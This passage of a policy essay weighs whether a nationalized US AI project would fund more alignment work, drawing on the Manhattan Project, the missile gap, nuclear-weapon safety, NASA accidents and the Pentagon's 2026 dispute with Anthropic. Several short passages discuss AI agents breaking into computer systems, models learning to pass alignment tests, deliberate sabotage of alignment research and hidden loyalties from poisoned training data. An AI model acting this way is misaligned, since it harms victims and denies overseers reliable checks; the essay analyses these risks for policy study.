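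| State project, merger provokes the rival strongly | 6 months | 50% faster | 6% | Rival draws level after one year |

As in the race model, a merger can help simply by removing a close domestic rival, which here raises the lead from two months to six. This is the best quantitative argument for consolidation, and it holds even if officials care no more about safety than executives do, as long as they are equally willing to use the time they have.

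A rival provoked into speeding up cuts further into the project's lead the longer the race lasts. If the merger adds three months to the lead and China speeds up by 25%, the two effects cancel out over one year. Over two years, China's speedup reduces the lead by six months, twice what the merger added. Consolidation therefore looks better if the race is short, or if the government merges the labs only shortly before it means to slow down.

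Two of the assumptions probably make the budget too small. Under the square-root rule, giving up half the compute slows capability research by only 29%, so a six-month lead lasts more than 20 months instead of 12. ChinaTalk similarly argues that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than you might expect, because each step in capability needs several times more compute. But the extra alignment compute would also have diminishing returns, as it does in Gan's model.

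The calculation also leaves out how much the rival learns from the leader. Chinese labs train models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. They also adopt methods others have already proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half. If American progress stopped, Chinese labs would soon have nothing new to copy. They might then need six to 13 months to catch up, since they could still learn from existing American models.

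A state project could make copying harder by keeping its models away from the public. But companies can also make copying harder to some extent without being nationalized. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and tries to detect attempts to extract it. The company says early evidence suggests this has cut the data available to copiers by 90–99%, although it expects them to find ways around the defenses.

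But no government would deliberately use up its whole lead. If it kept two months in reserve, a six-month lead would allow an alignment share of 37% over a year instead of 53%. If officials also feared that the true lead was only four months, the share would fall to 22%, the same as for the company with a close domestic rival. Aschenbrenner suggests a six-month delay, which would use up the entire lead by current estimates. Those estimates are only about a quarter to a third of the two years he considers healthy.

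### The German bomb

These budgets matter only if a government is willing to spend them. Critics of a national project argue that officials would fixate on the rival state, overestimate it, and keep racing even after learning that it was far behind. Two American weapons programs allow a rough test of this claim.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a weapon. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. British intelligence had largely worked this out by early 1944. That November, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, found a German physicist's papers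 in Strasbourg showing that the work was still at an early stage. The next spring, Alsos captured the main German scientists and their unfinished reactor, which left little doubt that Germany had not been close to a bomb.

The discovery had no visible effect on the project's budget. Spending declined after peaking in 1944, but only because the largest plants were nearly complete. Scientists at Los Alamos worked faster than ever in 1945 and tested a bomb in July, two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him.

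This supports the claim that a state project can outlive its original purpose. But the officials who continued it had other reasons to do so. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project's military committee had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. The project had already spent or committed most of its roughly $2 billion, and some leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. Delay would obviously have meant more deaths, and the scientists saw little safety benefit in waiting because they had already satisfied themselves that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

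By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had no close rival, but its leaders didn't see this as a reason to slow down and easily found new reasons to continue. This is a worrying precedent for AI. The leaders of an AI project far ahead of China might likewise turn to military or economic uses for its systems instead of using the lead to work on alignment. They would have a stronger reason to wait, though, if their own researchers told them that the system wasn't safe to build.

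### The missile gap

The government's own estimates of the "missile gap" were wrong. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made the supposed gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

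President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret U-2 flights had found no large missile deployment, but they covered only part of the country, and he couldn't reveal them to answer his critics. The uncertainty ended in September 1961, when intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

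By then Kennedy was president and had already accelerated the two main American missile programs, Minuteman and Polaris. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had privately told reporters in February that there was no gap. The official correction probably helped McNamara resist the Air Force, which wanted far more missiles, so it may have limited the buildup. But the buildup that the false estimate had helped to justify continued, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

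The estimate of August 1958 took three years to correct, about six times as long as the current American lead over China. If officials were wrong about a Chinese AI project for that long, they could spend the entire period of that lead racing a nonexistent rival. But a government doesn't have to give in to alarm. Eisenhower resisted much of the pressure to spend more, which depended on his having better information than his critics and being willing to lose the public argument.

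Officials can measure an AI lead much more easily than they could count hidden missiles, because China's leading companies release their models and anyone can test them. That is why the alarm over Kimi K3 could give way to a more moderate estimate within months. But if both countries moved their best systems into secret state projects, outsiders could no longer compare them. Each government would then have to rely on its own spies, and the agencies reporting on the rival might also benefit from a larger AI budget.

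### Who can agree to slow down

American AI companies also invoked competition with China while moving ahead at full speed, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). After a series of incidents with their models, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some form of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. This is some evidence against the idea that a state would be quicker than a company to use a lead for safety. It isn't conclusive, because a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown until somebody enforces one, and a common rule would also hold back its rivals.

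The administration's arguments fit the fixation charge better. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July, while still in the job, he cited China's progress as a reason not to slow development through excessive regulation. By the calculation above, a lead of six to nine months would allow six to nine months of full research effort on alignment, but Sacks treated it as a reason to hurry. An official with his views who controlled the labs would have more time for alignment than any company has now, but would probably use little of it.

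Only governments can reach an agreement between the United States and China. A company can't sign a treaty, inspect a foreign data center or punish a foreign developer for cheating. If mutual restraint is the only way to get a long pause, even a company that cared deeply about safety would need its government's help. Supporters of a national project add that its leaders would have direct access to the president and to the agencies that negotiate such agreements.

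Aschenbrenner considers a treaty on AI safety fanciful, at least while the race is close. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke the agreement could win before the other side reacted. He therefore wants the United States to get clearly ahead first and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. But China has strong reason to speed up, or to attack the American project, before the United States reaches that position.

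The missile race offers a more hopeful precedent. The satellites that disproved the missile gap also let each side count the other's launchers, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limits that each could check from space. AI development may be harder to monitor, since a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or to records of their use.

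Such an agreement doesn't require public ownership. Private contractors such as Boeing built the American missiles that the 1972 agreement limited. The government could promise restraint because it decided how many missiles to buy. AI companies have other customers, so the government would need legal power over their training runs, but Congress could grant that power without nationalizing them. The government could pause its own project more quickly, but China might find it harder to verify a pause in a secret government program than in companies that outside auditors could inspect.

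The United States might also be able to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying the release of new models might widen the lead, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. If that is right, the government could use part of the lead for alignment by regulating its companies, without a merger that might provoke China to speed up.

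## Official caution and the fear of accidents

A government that owned the labs might slow down because its officials feared an accident. If an AI system under their control caused a disaster, the public would know whom to blame, but few voters would thank them for finishing a few months early. The state would also bear more of the damage than a company's shareholders would. This caution is the main reason, after freedom from commercial pressure, to expect a state to spend more on alignment than companies do. Some government programs have been very careful with dangerous technology, but others ignored warnings for years.

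### From harm to blame to spending

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could cause an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth at most $20 billion to the shareholders, but $200 billion to a government that counts all the damage. The government should therefore be willing to pay ten times as much for it.

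But governments act through officials, who don't personally lose $20 trillion. They risk their jobs and reputations, so the argument works only if fear of blame makes them behave as though the damage were their own. For fear of blame to do this, the accident must happen while they are in office, or soon enough afterward to hurt them, and investigators must be able to trace it to their decisions. The officials also need to know which measures would make an accident less likely, and have the power to fund them.

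Officials who fear being blamed for an accident may still reject a precaution if it makes falling behind a rival likely enough. Suppose an official expects 10 units of blame for an accident and 1 unit for letting a rival get ahead. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points reduces the expected blame by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units. If it also raises the chance of falling behind by 25 points, it adds 0.25 units, so the official rejects it. Critics blamed President Eisenhower for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, although the "missile gap" didn't exist.

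Alignment research delays a project by using its chips. Procedures, training courses and sign-offs use hardly any, so a nervous official can add them without delaying the project much. Reason (1997) describes how organizations respond to incidents by writing another procedure, or by blaming and retraining the staff. These responses may do nothing to prevent the next accident, but they relieve anxiety because the organization appears to be doing something. A frightened government could therefore report a larger safety budget without learning more about alignment. In the formula R × a × q, a would appear to rise while q fell.

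Officials can also avoid blame by keeping accidents secret. In the late 1960s, the official US list of serious nuclear-weapon accidents had 13 entries. A study for Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Most of these incidents were presumably much less serious than the 13, but the public couldn't hold anyone responsible for incidents it didn't know about.

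Scholars disagree about how well any organization can control such risks. According to high-reliability theory, organizations can control them well if they have the right habits. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several, including leaders who put safety first, independent checks, authority for the people closest to a danger, and learning from near misses. Normal-accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part quickly spreads to others.

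The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons and found previously unknown near-accidents. In *The limits of safety*, he largely sides with the pessimists and argues that political maneuvering and even cover-ups limited what the military learned. In a similarly titled paper, *Limits of safety*, he partly blames the narrow interests of people inside these organizations. For example, an officer who reports a near miss may be reporting his own mistake.

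### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to consider an accident that would have killed everyone. The physicist Edward Teller told his colleagues that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, immediately dismissed the idea, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, took it more seriously. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

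Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin set out the analysis in report LA-602. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose energy as its electrons gave off radiation, so the reaction would die out if the losses were always larger than the gains. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts. Even so, the calculated losses exceeded the gains. The margin became thin at extreme temperatures, but reaching them would have taken far larger bombs than any under consideration.

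This safety research took only a few physicists' time and, because the answer was reassuring, didn't delay the bomb. The project's leaders could have stopped the work if the answer had been different, but no outside body seems to have checked the calculation. LA-602 dates from April 1946, according to the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, though popular accounts sometimes date it to six months before the first bomb test in July 1945. The project must therefore have relied on earlier calculations when it went ahead. Even LA-602 ended by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

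The scientists presumably studied this question because they cared about the outcome and understood the physics well enough to see the danger. Fear of blame can't explain their decision, since nobody would have been left to blame them. A state AI project's precautions against the very worst outcomes would likewise depend on what its staff understood and cared about.

### Safer warheads, slowly

The government set safety standards for nuclear weapons quickly but took a long time to meet them. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times. After the Greenland crash, the military tightened its limits on the risk of accidental detonation, and Sandia set up a department for weapon safety.

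The best-known standard is one-point safety. The ordinary explosive in a warhead has to compress the plutonium evenly from all sides to cause a nuclear explosion, but a fire or a crash would more likely set it off at a single point. In that case, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT had to be no more than one in a million. The design had to meet this limit without an added safety device. A separate standard limited the chance of premature detonation caused by faulty components to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident.

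In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) examined for a congressional committee how far the weapons met these standards. In 1972, Sandia developed an electrical safety system that isolates the parts needed for detonation behind two "strong links", switches that close only when they receive particular signals. The warhead also needs a "weak link" to detonate, and this is designed to fail in a fire before the strong links do. Each strong link fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both fail in fewer than one accident in a million.

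Sagan objects that backup devices often share hidden weaknesses. If a shared weakness let one accident in 10,000 defeat both strong links, the true risk would be about a hundred times the calculated figure. The weak link partly deals with this problem, but Drell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

They considered the system relatively simple and inexpensive, and saw no technical reason for delay. But weapons with it did not enter the stockpile until 1977, and by 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it. One weapon without it was the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers on alert. People had raised concerns about the missile since 1974, because a fire on the aircraft could have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion.

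In May 1990, Energy Department officials told the Senate that all American weapons were safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). About two weeks later, when officials could no longer keep the danger secret, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers. The change had taken 16 years. The laboratories could recommend it, but only the Pentagon could order it.

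Safety also competed with military performance in new weapons. Insensitive high explosive detonates only at impact speeds of around 1,200 miles per hour, compared with 100 for conventional explosive, but it contains only two-thirds as much energy per pound. In 1983, the government chose conventional explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. The safer explosive would have meant slightly weaker warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety benefit insignificant because the missiles would be isolated on submarines and at their bases. Seven years later, Drell and colleagues thought the risk was uncertain enough to justify reviewing whether to redesign the missile.

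No American nuclear weapon has accidentally caused a nuclear explosion. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged in 1995 that the government had mostly resolved the concerns of Drell and colleagues, largely by retiring older weapons. Many of those weapons were no longer needed after the Cold War, so their retirement isn't strong evidence that officials were willing to pay for safety.

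### The Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, and directed it for 34 years. NASA (2003) counted 27 reactor designs, 210 nuclear-powered ships and over 5,400 reactor-years of operation in the program since 1948. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which studied the Navy as a model for NASA, found that the Navy had never had a reactor accident.

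The manager responsible for a project's schedule could make a critical decision only if the technical managers whose areas it affected agreed. The program had no need for a separate safety office, since every engineer was responsible for safety. Its leaders encouraged dissent, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, they had to look for its weaknesses themselves. The program also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger disaster, which had happened at a different agency.

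Each director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, long enough to still be in office when an early mistake causes an accident. This meets one condition for fear of blame to make officials careful, because an official who expects to leave in two years has much less reason to worry about a reactor that might fail in five.

Still, a record without accidents doesn't prove the risk was tiny. If the true rate had been one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would have had about a 5% chance of getting through 5,500 reactor-years without one. The record also covers only reactor accidents, so it excludes the loss of two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968.

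Two months after the Thresher sank, the Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. Until a submarine passed an independent inspection, the Navy restricted its depth and maneuvers, giving up some military performance for safety in the middle of the Cold War. SUBSAFE was also largely protected from budget pressure. The difference from the Trident warhead may be partly that a submarine with a failed reactor or a flooded hull can't fight, so safety and performance conflicted less.

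### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

NASA shows how quickly caution can fade. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created an outside panel to advise on safety and required NASA to set up safety offices. But these offices got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

The Space Shuttle's safety program had almost no say in the decision to launch Challenger, which was lost in January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that no one had invited a safety representative to the teleconference with the rocket's manufacturer the day before the launch. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, for a total of about a third of a full-time job.

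Hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. During the first nine flights, engineers had found only one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint. From the tenth flight onward, problems appeared on more than half of the missions, but nobody analyzed the trend. One of NASA's safety tests had probably made matters worse. Technicians had doubled the air pressure in their leak checks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, giving hot gas a path to the seals. Yet a senior NASA official heard that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

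Managers had come to treat the seal problems as an "acceptable flight risk", in the words of the commission's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as an organization gradually coming to see anomalies as normal. NASA had also declared the Shuttle operational after a few test flights and concluded that routine flights needed less checking, so it cut its safety staff while flying more often.

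NASA received much of the blame for the disaster, but its safety staff gained little lasting independence. The agency set up a safety office at headquarters, whose head still had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere. In 1990, congressional auditors reported that safety offices at the field centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and NASA kept this arrangement. During the 1990s, the Shuttle program's budget and workforce shrank by 40%, according to Warwick. In 2002, a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

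In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the Space Shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had struck Shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster, so managers treated it as a maintenance issue and refused to have the damage photographed in orbit. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus". This is an example of the paperwork that Reason describes.

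Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, expected cost and schedule pressures to return within a year to 18 months. According to SpaceNews, he wanted a permanent process for raising safety concerns that didn't rely on top managers to step in. *History As Cause*, a chapter of the board's report, adds that NASA couldn't solve its problems simply by replacing people. This is a problem for the argument from blame, because the public usually blames individuals, and an agency can fire them instead of making a more expensive reform.

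### What separated the good records from the bad

All four programs belonged to the same government, so public ownership can't explain why some were more careful than others. Their caution depended more on whether someone had the power to stop work and how much would be lost by stopping.

| Program | Who could stop the work | What safety cost the mission | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of atmospheric ignition | The project's own leaders | Almost nothing, since the answer was reassuring | Correct answer, without outside review |
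| Nuclear-weapon safety | Defense officials; laboratories could only warn | Often weight, range or time in service | No accidental nuclear explosion, but only half the weapons had the new electrical safety system by 1990 |
| Naval reactors | Technical managers as well as the project manager | Time and money, but a safe reactor was also more dependable | No reactor accident |
| Space Shuttle | Managers responsible for cost and schedule | Delays and money | Two Shuttles and 14 astronauts lost |

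The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people who set technical safety requirements, or allow exceptions to them, should be independent of managers who have to meet a budget and a schedule. One of its examples is the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credits the independent checks for the lower failure rate, although the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

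A state AI project's equivalent would be an alignment chief who could stop a training run, controlled a reserved supply of chips and stayed in the job for many years. Money alone wouldn't be enough. NASA's safety staff, for example, often lacked the authority to act on what they knew. But this structure doesn't require nationalization. Naval Reactors relies on three main contractors, and Congress could require a similar veto inside private labs.

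These four cases aren't a representative sample. Three of them became famous partly because something went wrong or could have gone terribly wrong, while programs with ordinary safety records attract few historians. The Columbia board picked its model organizations because they had done well, so it couldn't show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. None of the four cases involves a private AI lab, or a private owner running the same technology under similar conditions.

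Hindsight adds a further bias, because investigators look for warnings after a disaster and usually find them. Schulman (2025), in *If the Reagan Airport Crash Was “Waiting to Happen”*, notes that pilots had reported near misses with military helicopters at Reagan National Airport for more than 30 years before the fatal collision. That history is damning, but to know how useful warnings are, you would also need to count the times nobody acted on a warning and no disaster followed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center responsible for the shuttle's boosters, says that later writers on Challenger mostly relied on the commission's evidence and repeated its view that bad communication was to blame. Many accounts of the same accident may therefore contain little independent evidence.

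Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the lessons of high-reliability organizations carry over to complex, high-risk systems. Their doubt probably applies even more to AI. The Navy controlled every change to its reactors and had decades to learn how they behaved, while AI developers often replace their best model within months.

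### How alignment failures differ from ordinary accidents

Officials may not fear an accident caused by misalignment, because there may be few warning signs. NASA engineers could recover a shuttle booster after a launch and inspect its seals for damage, but no comparable inspection can yet reliably show a model's goals. Unlike an O-ring, a model can also learn to pass an inspection, so training it until it passes its alignment tests could make misalignment harder to detect, much as NASA's leak check damaged the joints it was supposed to protect.

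Even visible warnings can become routine. If Anthropic's staff saw thousands of blocked agent actions every month and nothing terrible happened, they could start to see them as normal, as NASA did with foam strikes on the space shuttle before the Columbia accident. Someone would need to check whether the blocked actions were becoming more frequent or more sophisticated, and have enough authority to act if they were.

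Experience is also less useful with AI. The Navy could learn from thousands of reactor-years of operation, and even from the loss of a submarine, because the rest of the fleet survived. A catastrophe caused by a highly capable AI system might leave no chance to apply its lessons. Developers can study failures in weaker models, but a stronger model may fail in ways that the weaker ones couldn't.

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition faced an unprecedented problem, but they could calculate an upper limit on the energy a reaction would release. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable limit for an AI system more capable than its operators. If officials applied the physicists' policy of exaggerating every danger, they would probably have to stop building more capable systems. If they were unwilling to stop, they would have to decide how much risk to accept without a reliable estimate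 of it.

Investigators may also disagree about what caused an AI failure. The Challenger investigators could trace the shuttle's loss to a particular seal and to the people who approved the launch. When an AI agent does something harmful, the cause could be its aims, a badly designed training environment, a user's instructions or a mistake in a test's setup. Several of these may contribute at once, which makes it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else. The explanation officials accept determines what they pay for. If they see a break-in by AI agents as a security failure, they will buy stronger barriers and more monitoring, even if the agents' aims were the deeper problem.

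The 2026 break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless strengthen the argument from blame, because they may be actual alignment failures rather than just researchers' predictions of them. A state might respond to such failures more strongly than the two companies did, but the incidents don't show that it would.

Break-ins are unusually visible because an outside victim can notice them and complain. If an AI system deliberately did poor alignment research, it might harm nobody outside the lab for years. Officials worried about blame would therefore have a stronger incentive to prevent break-ins than to find this kind of sabotage.

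A state project would also have more to fear than a company if its AI broke into foreign computer systems, because a foreign government might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. That would give officials a good reason to pay for prevention, but also a reason to deny responsibility afterward. If they classified what had happened, alignment researchers outside the project couldn't learn from it.

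## Military aims and which alignment work they would fund

Military aims would probably affect which alignment problems a state project studied more than how much it spent on alignment. Critics of nationalization expect a security state to use AI mainly for cyber operations, weapons and intelligence analysis. They expect these uses to get chips and staff first, and alignment research to get what is left. But a military also has to trust its weapons, which gives it good reason to fund some kinds of alignment work. For example, a government sometimes wants an AI system to break into foreign computers, but only when ordered to.

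### The weaponization argument

Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names military dependence as one of four developments that could push Washington toward much closer control of the labs. If commanders relied on frontier models for targeting or cyber operations, the government would demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. This dependence may have already begun, since the article mentions reports that the National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that took over a lab for such reasons would have military work for its models from the first day.

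The Pentagon's current plans suggest what work the military would fund. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War (2026). He launched seven priority projects, none about alignment. One develops AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years.

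Project leaders have to demonstrate progress every month and get a first version to users within six months. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Alignment research would do badly by these measures, because preventing an accident doesn't raise either one.

Hegseth went further in September, when he announced a command for drones and other autonomous systems (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The office preparing it can recommend moving military investment toward such systems (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Its leaders plan to expand or cut systems based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). The command is still a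 proposal, with a target date of October 2027.

The weaponization argument does not account for military users partly replacing customers. In Gan's reference case, customers take up 45% of a lab's compute. The Pentagon wants to give AI models to all three million of its staff, but commercial developers serve far more people than that. A state project that stopped selling to the public could therefore probably meet the military's everyday needs with chips left over.

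But a company can make its customers wait when chips are short, whereas a state project could hardly do that to commanders in a crisis. The project would also train specialized models for weapons and cyber operations, which is capability research. Keeping staff on alignment might be even harder than reserving chips for it. An engineer who understands why models fail in unfamiliar conditions is useful to both an alignment team and a drone program, and the drone program has to show results within six months.

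### Alignment work by military use

Some alignment work would help a military carry out its missions, and some would get in the way.

| Alignment work | Example | Value to a military owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability under orders | Making sure that drones obey a recall order when an enemy feeds them false data | High |
| Detection of hidden loyalties | Checking whether a planning model gives worse advice when a particular country is involved | High |
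| Prevention of unauthorized action | Keeping a cyber agent from attacking a hospital network next to its assigned target | High |
| Refusal of harmful orders | Training a model not to build profiles of protesters from purchased location data | Mixed, and often an obstacle |
| Alignment of far more capable systems | Finding ways for people to check plans too complex for them to follow | Low in the near term |

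A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves someone other than its operator. For example, a foreign spy might tamper with its training data, or an employee might train it to favor the company that built it. Research on detecting such loyalties could be valuable well beyond the military, because a model that acquired the wrong aim by accident may look much the same as one that a spy corrupted. Both behave well until they have a chance to act on their aims. A counterintelligence budget could therefore pay for research on detecting hidden aims, one of the hardest problems in alignment. But it could also go to background checks on staff and tighter control of training data, which would do nothing about aims that arise by accident.

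If the government develops a model and doesn't want it to refuse requests, removing the refusals doesn't make the model less aligned, but it does remove a protection against the abuse of power that Dario Amodei warned about on CBS.

A military would want its model to reject some orders, such as those from an enemy who has stolen a password or an officer who lacks the authority to give them. The state would therefore still need methods for making a model refuse reliably under pressure, but would apply them to different orders than a private lab would.

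Alignment research for far more capable systems has no obvious military customer. A commander who needs a working drone this year gains nothing from a method for supervising a model that may exist in three years. The research also needs the strongest available models and people who know them well, so it competes with current missions for both.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented conflict between military aims and a developer's safeguards is between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The military and intelligence agencies used Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic didn't allow its use for mass surveillance of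 Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Hegseth's January strategy conflicted with these limits by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days and to avoid models whose usage policies might restrict lawful military applications.

After months of negotiation, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both restrictions, as ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems if the company refused, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted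 each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

He refused both demands the day before the deadline. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defense, but he considered current models too unreliable for them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

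On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he made formal on 3 March under two separate laws. The government does not appear to have carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, but none with Anthropic.

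Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, a federal court in California struck one down as an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority also held that the law did not require hostile intent by the developer.

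The judges also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. By then, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the problems with refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged them to decline (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to hear it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December. The surviving designation still allows the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's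 products from its systems.

### What the dispute reveals about the state's wishes

The government clearly wanted the final say over how it used the model, and it was willing to punish an American company to get it. It also treated refusals as a defect. This supports the view that a state project would put little effort into training models to refuse their owner's orders. But wanting a contract without restrictions doesn't mean the government planned to build fully autonomous weapons. Officials may only have objected to a supplier having a veto over any lawful operation.

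The dispute is much weaker evidence about research budgets. As a customer, the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's product, but it didn't decide how Anthropic divided its chips between capability research and alignment. Its contract was worth at most about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

The rejected offer of joint research is the closest thing to evidence about the Pentagon's research priorities. It suggests that officials considered reliability research less urgent than unrestricted access. But only Anthropic's account of the offer is public. The Pentagon might also have wanted the research, but not with a company it was about to blacklist.

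The case may still reduce spending on safeguards at private companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court in October that the ruling could discourage developers from building safeguards. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. If they are right, the state can already discourage one kind of alignment work without owning a lab. The effect is probably limited while government contracts bring in far less money than sales to other customers, many of whom want safeguards.

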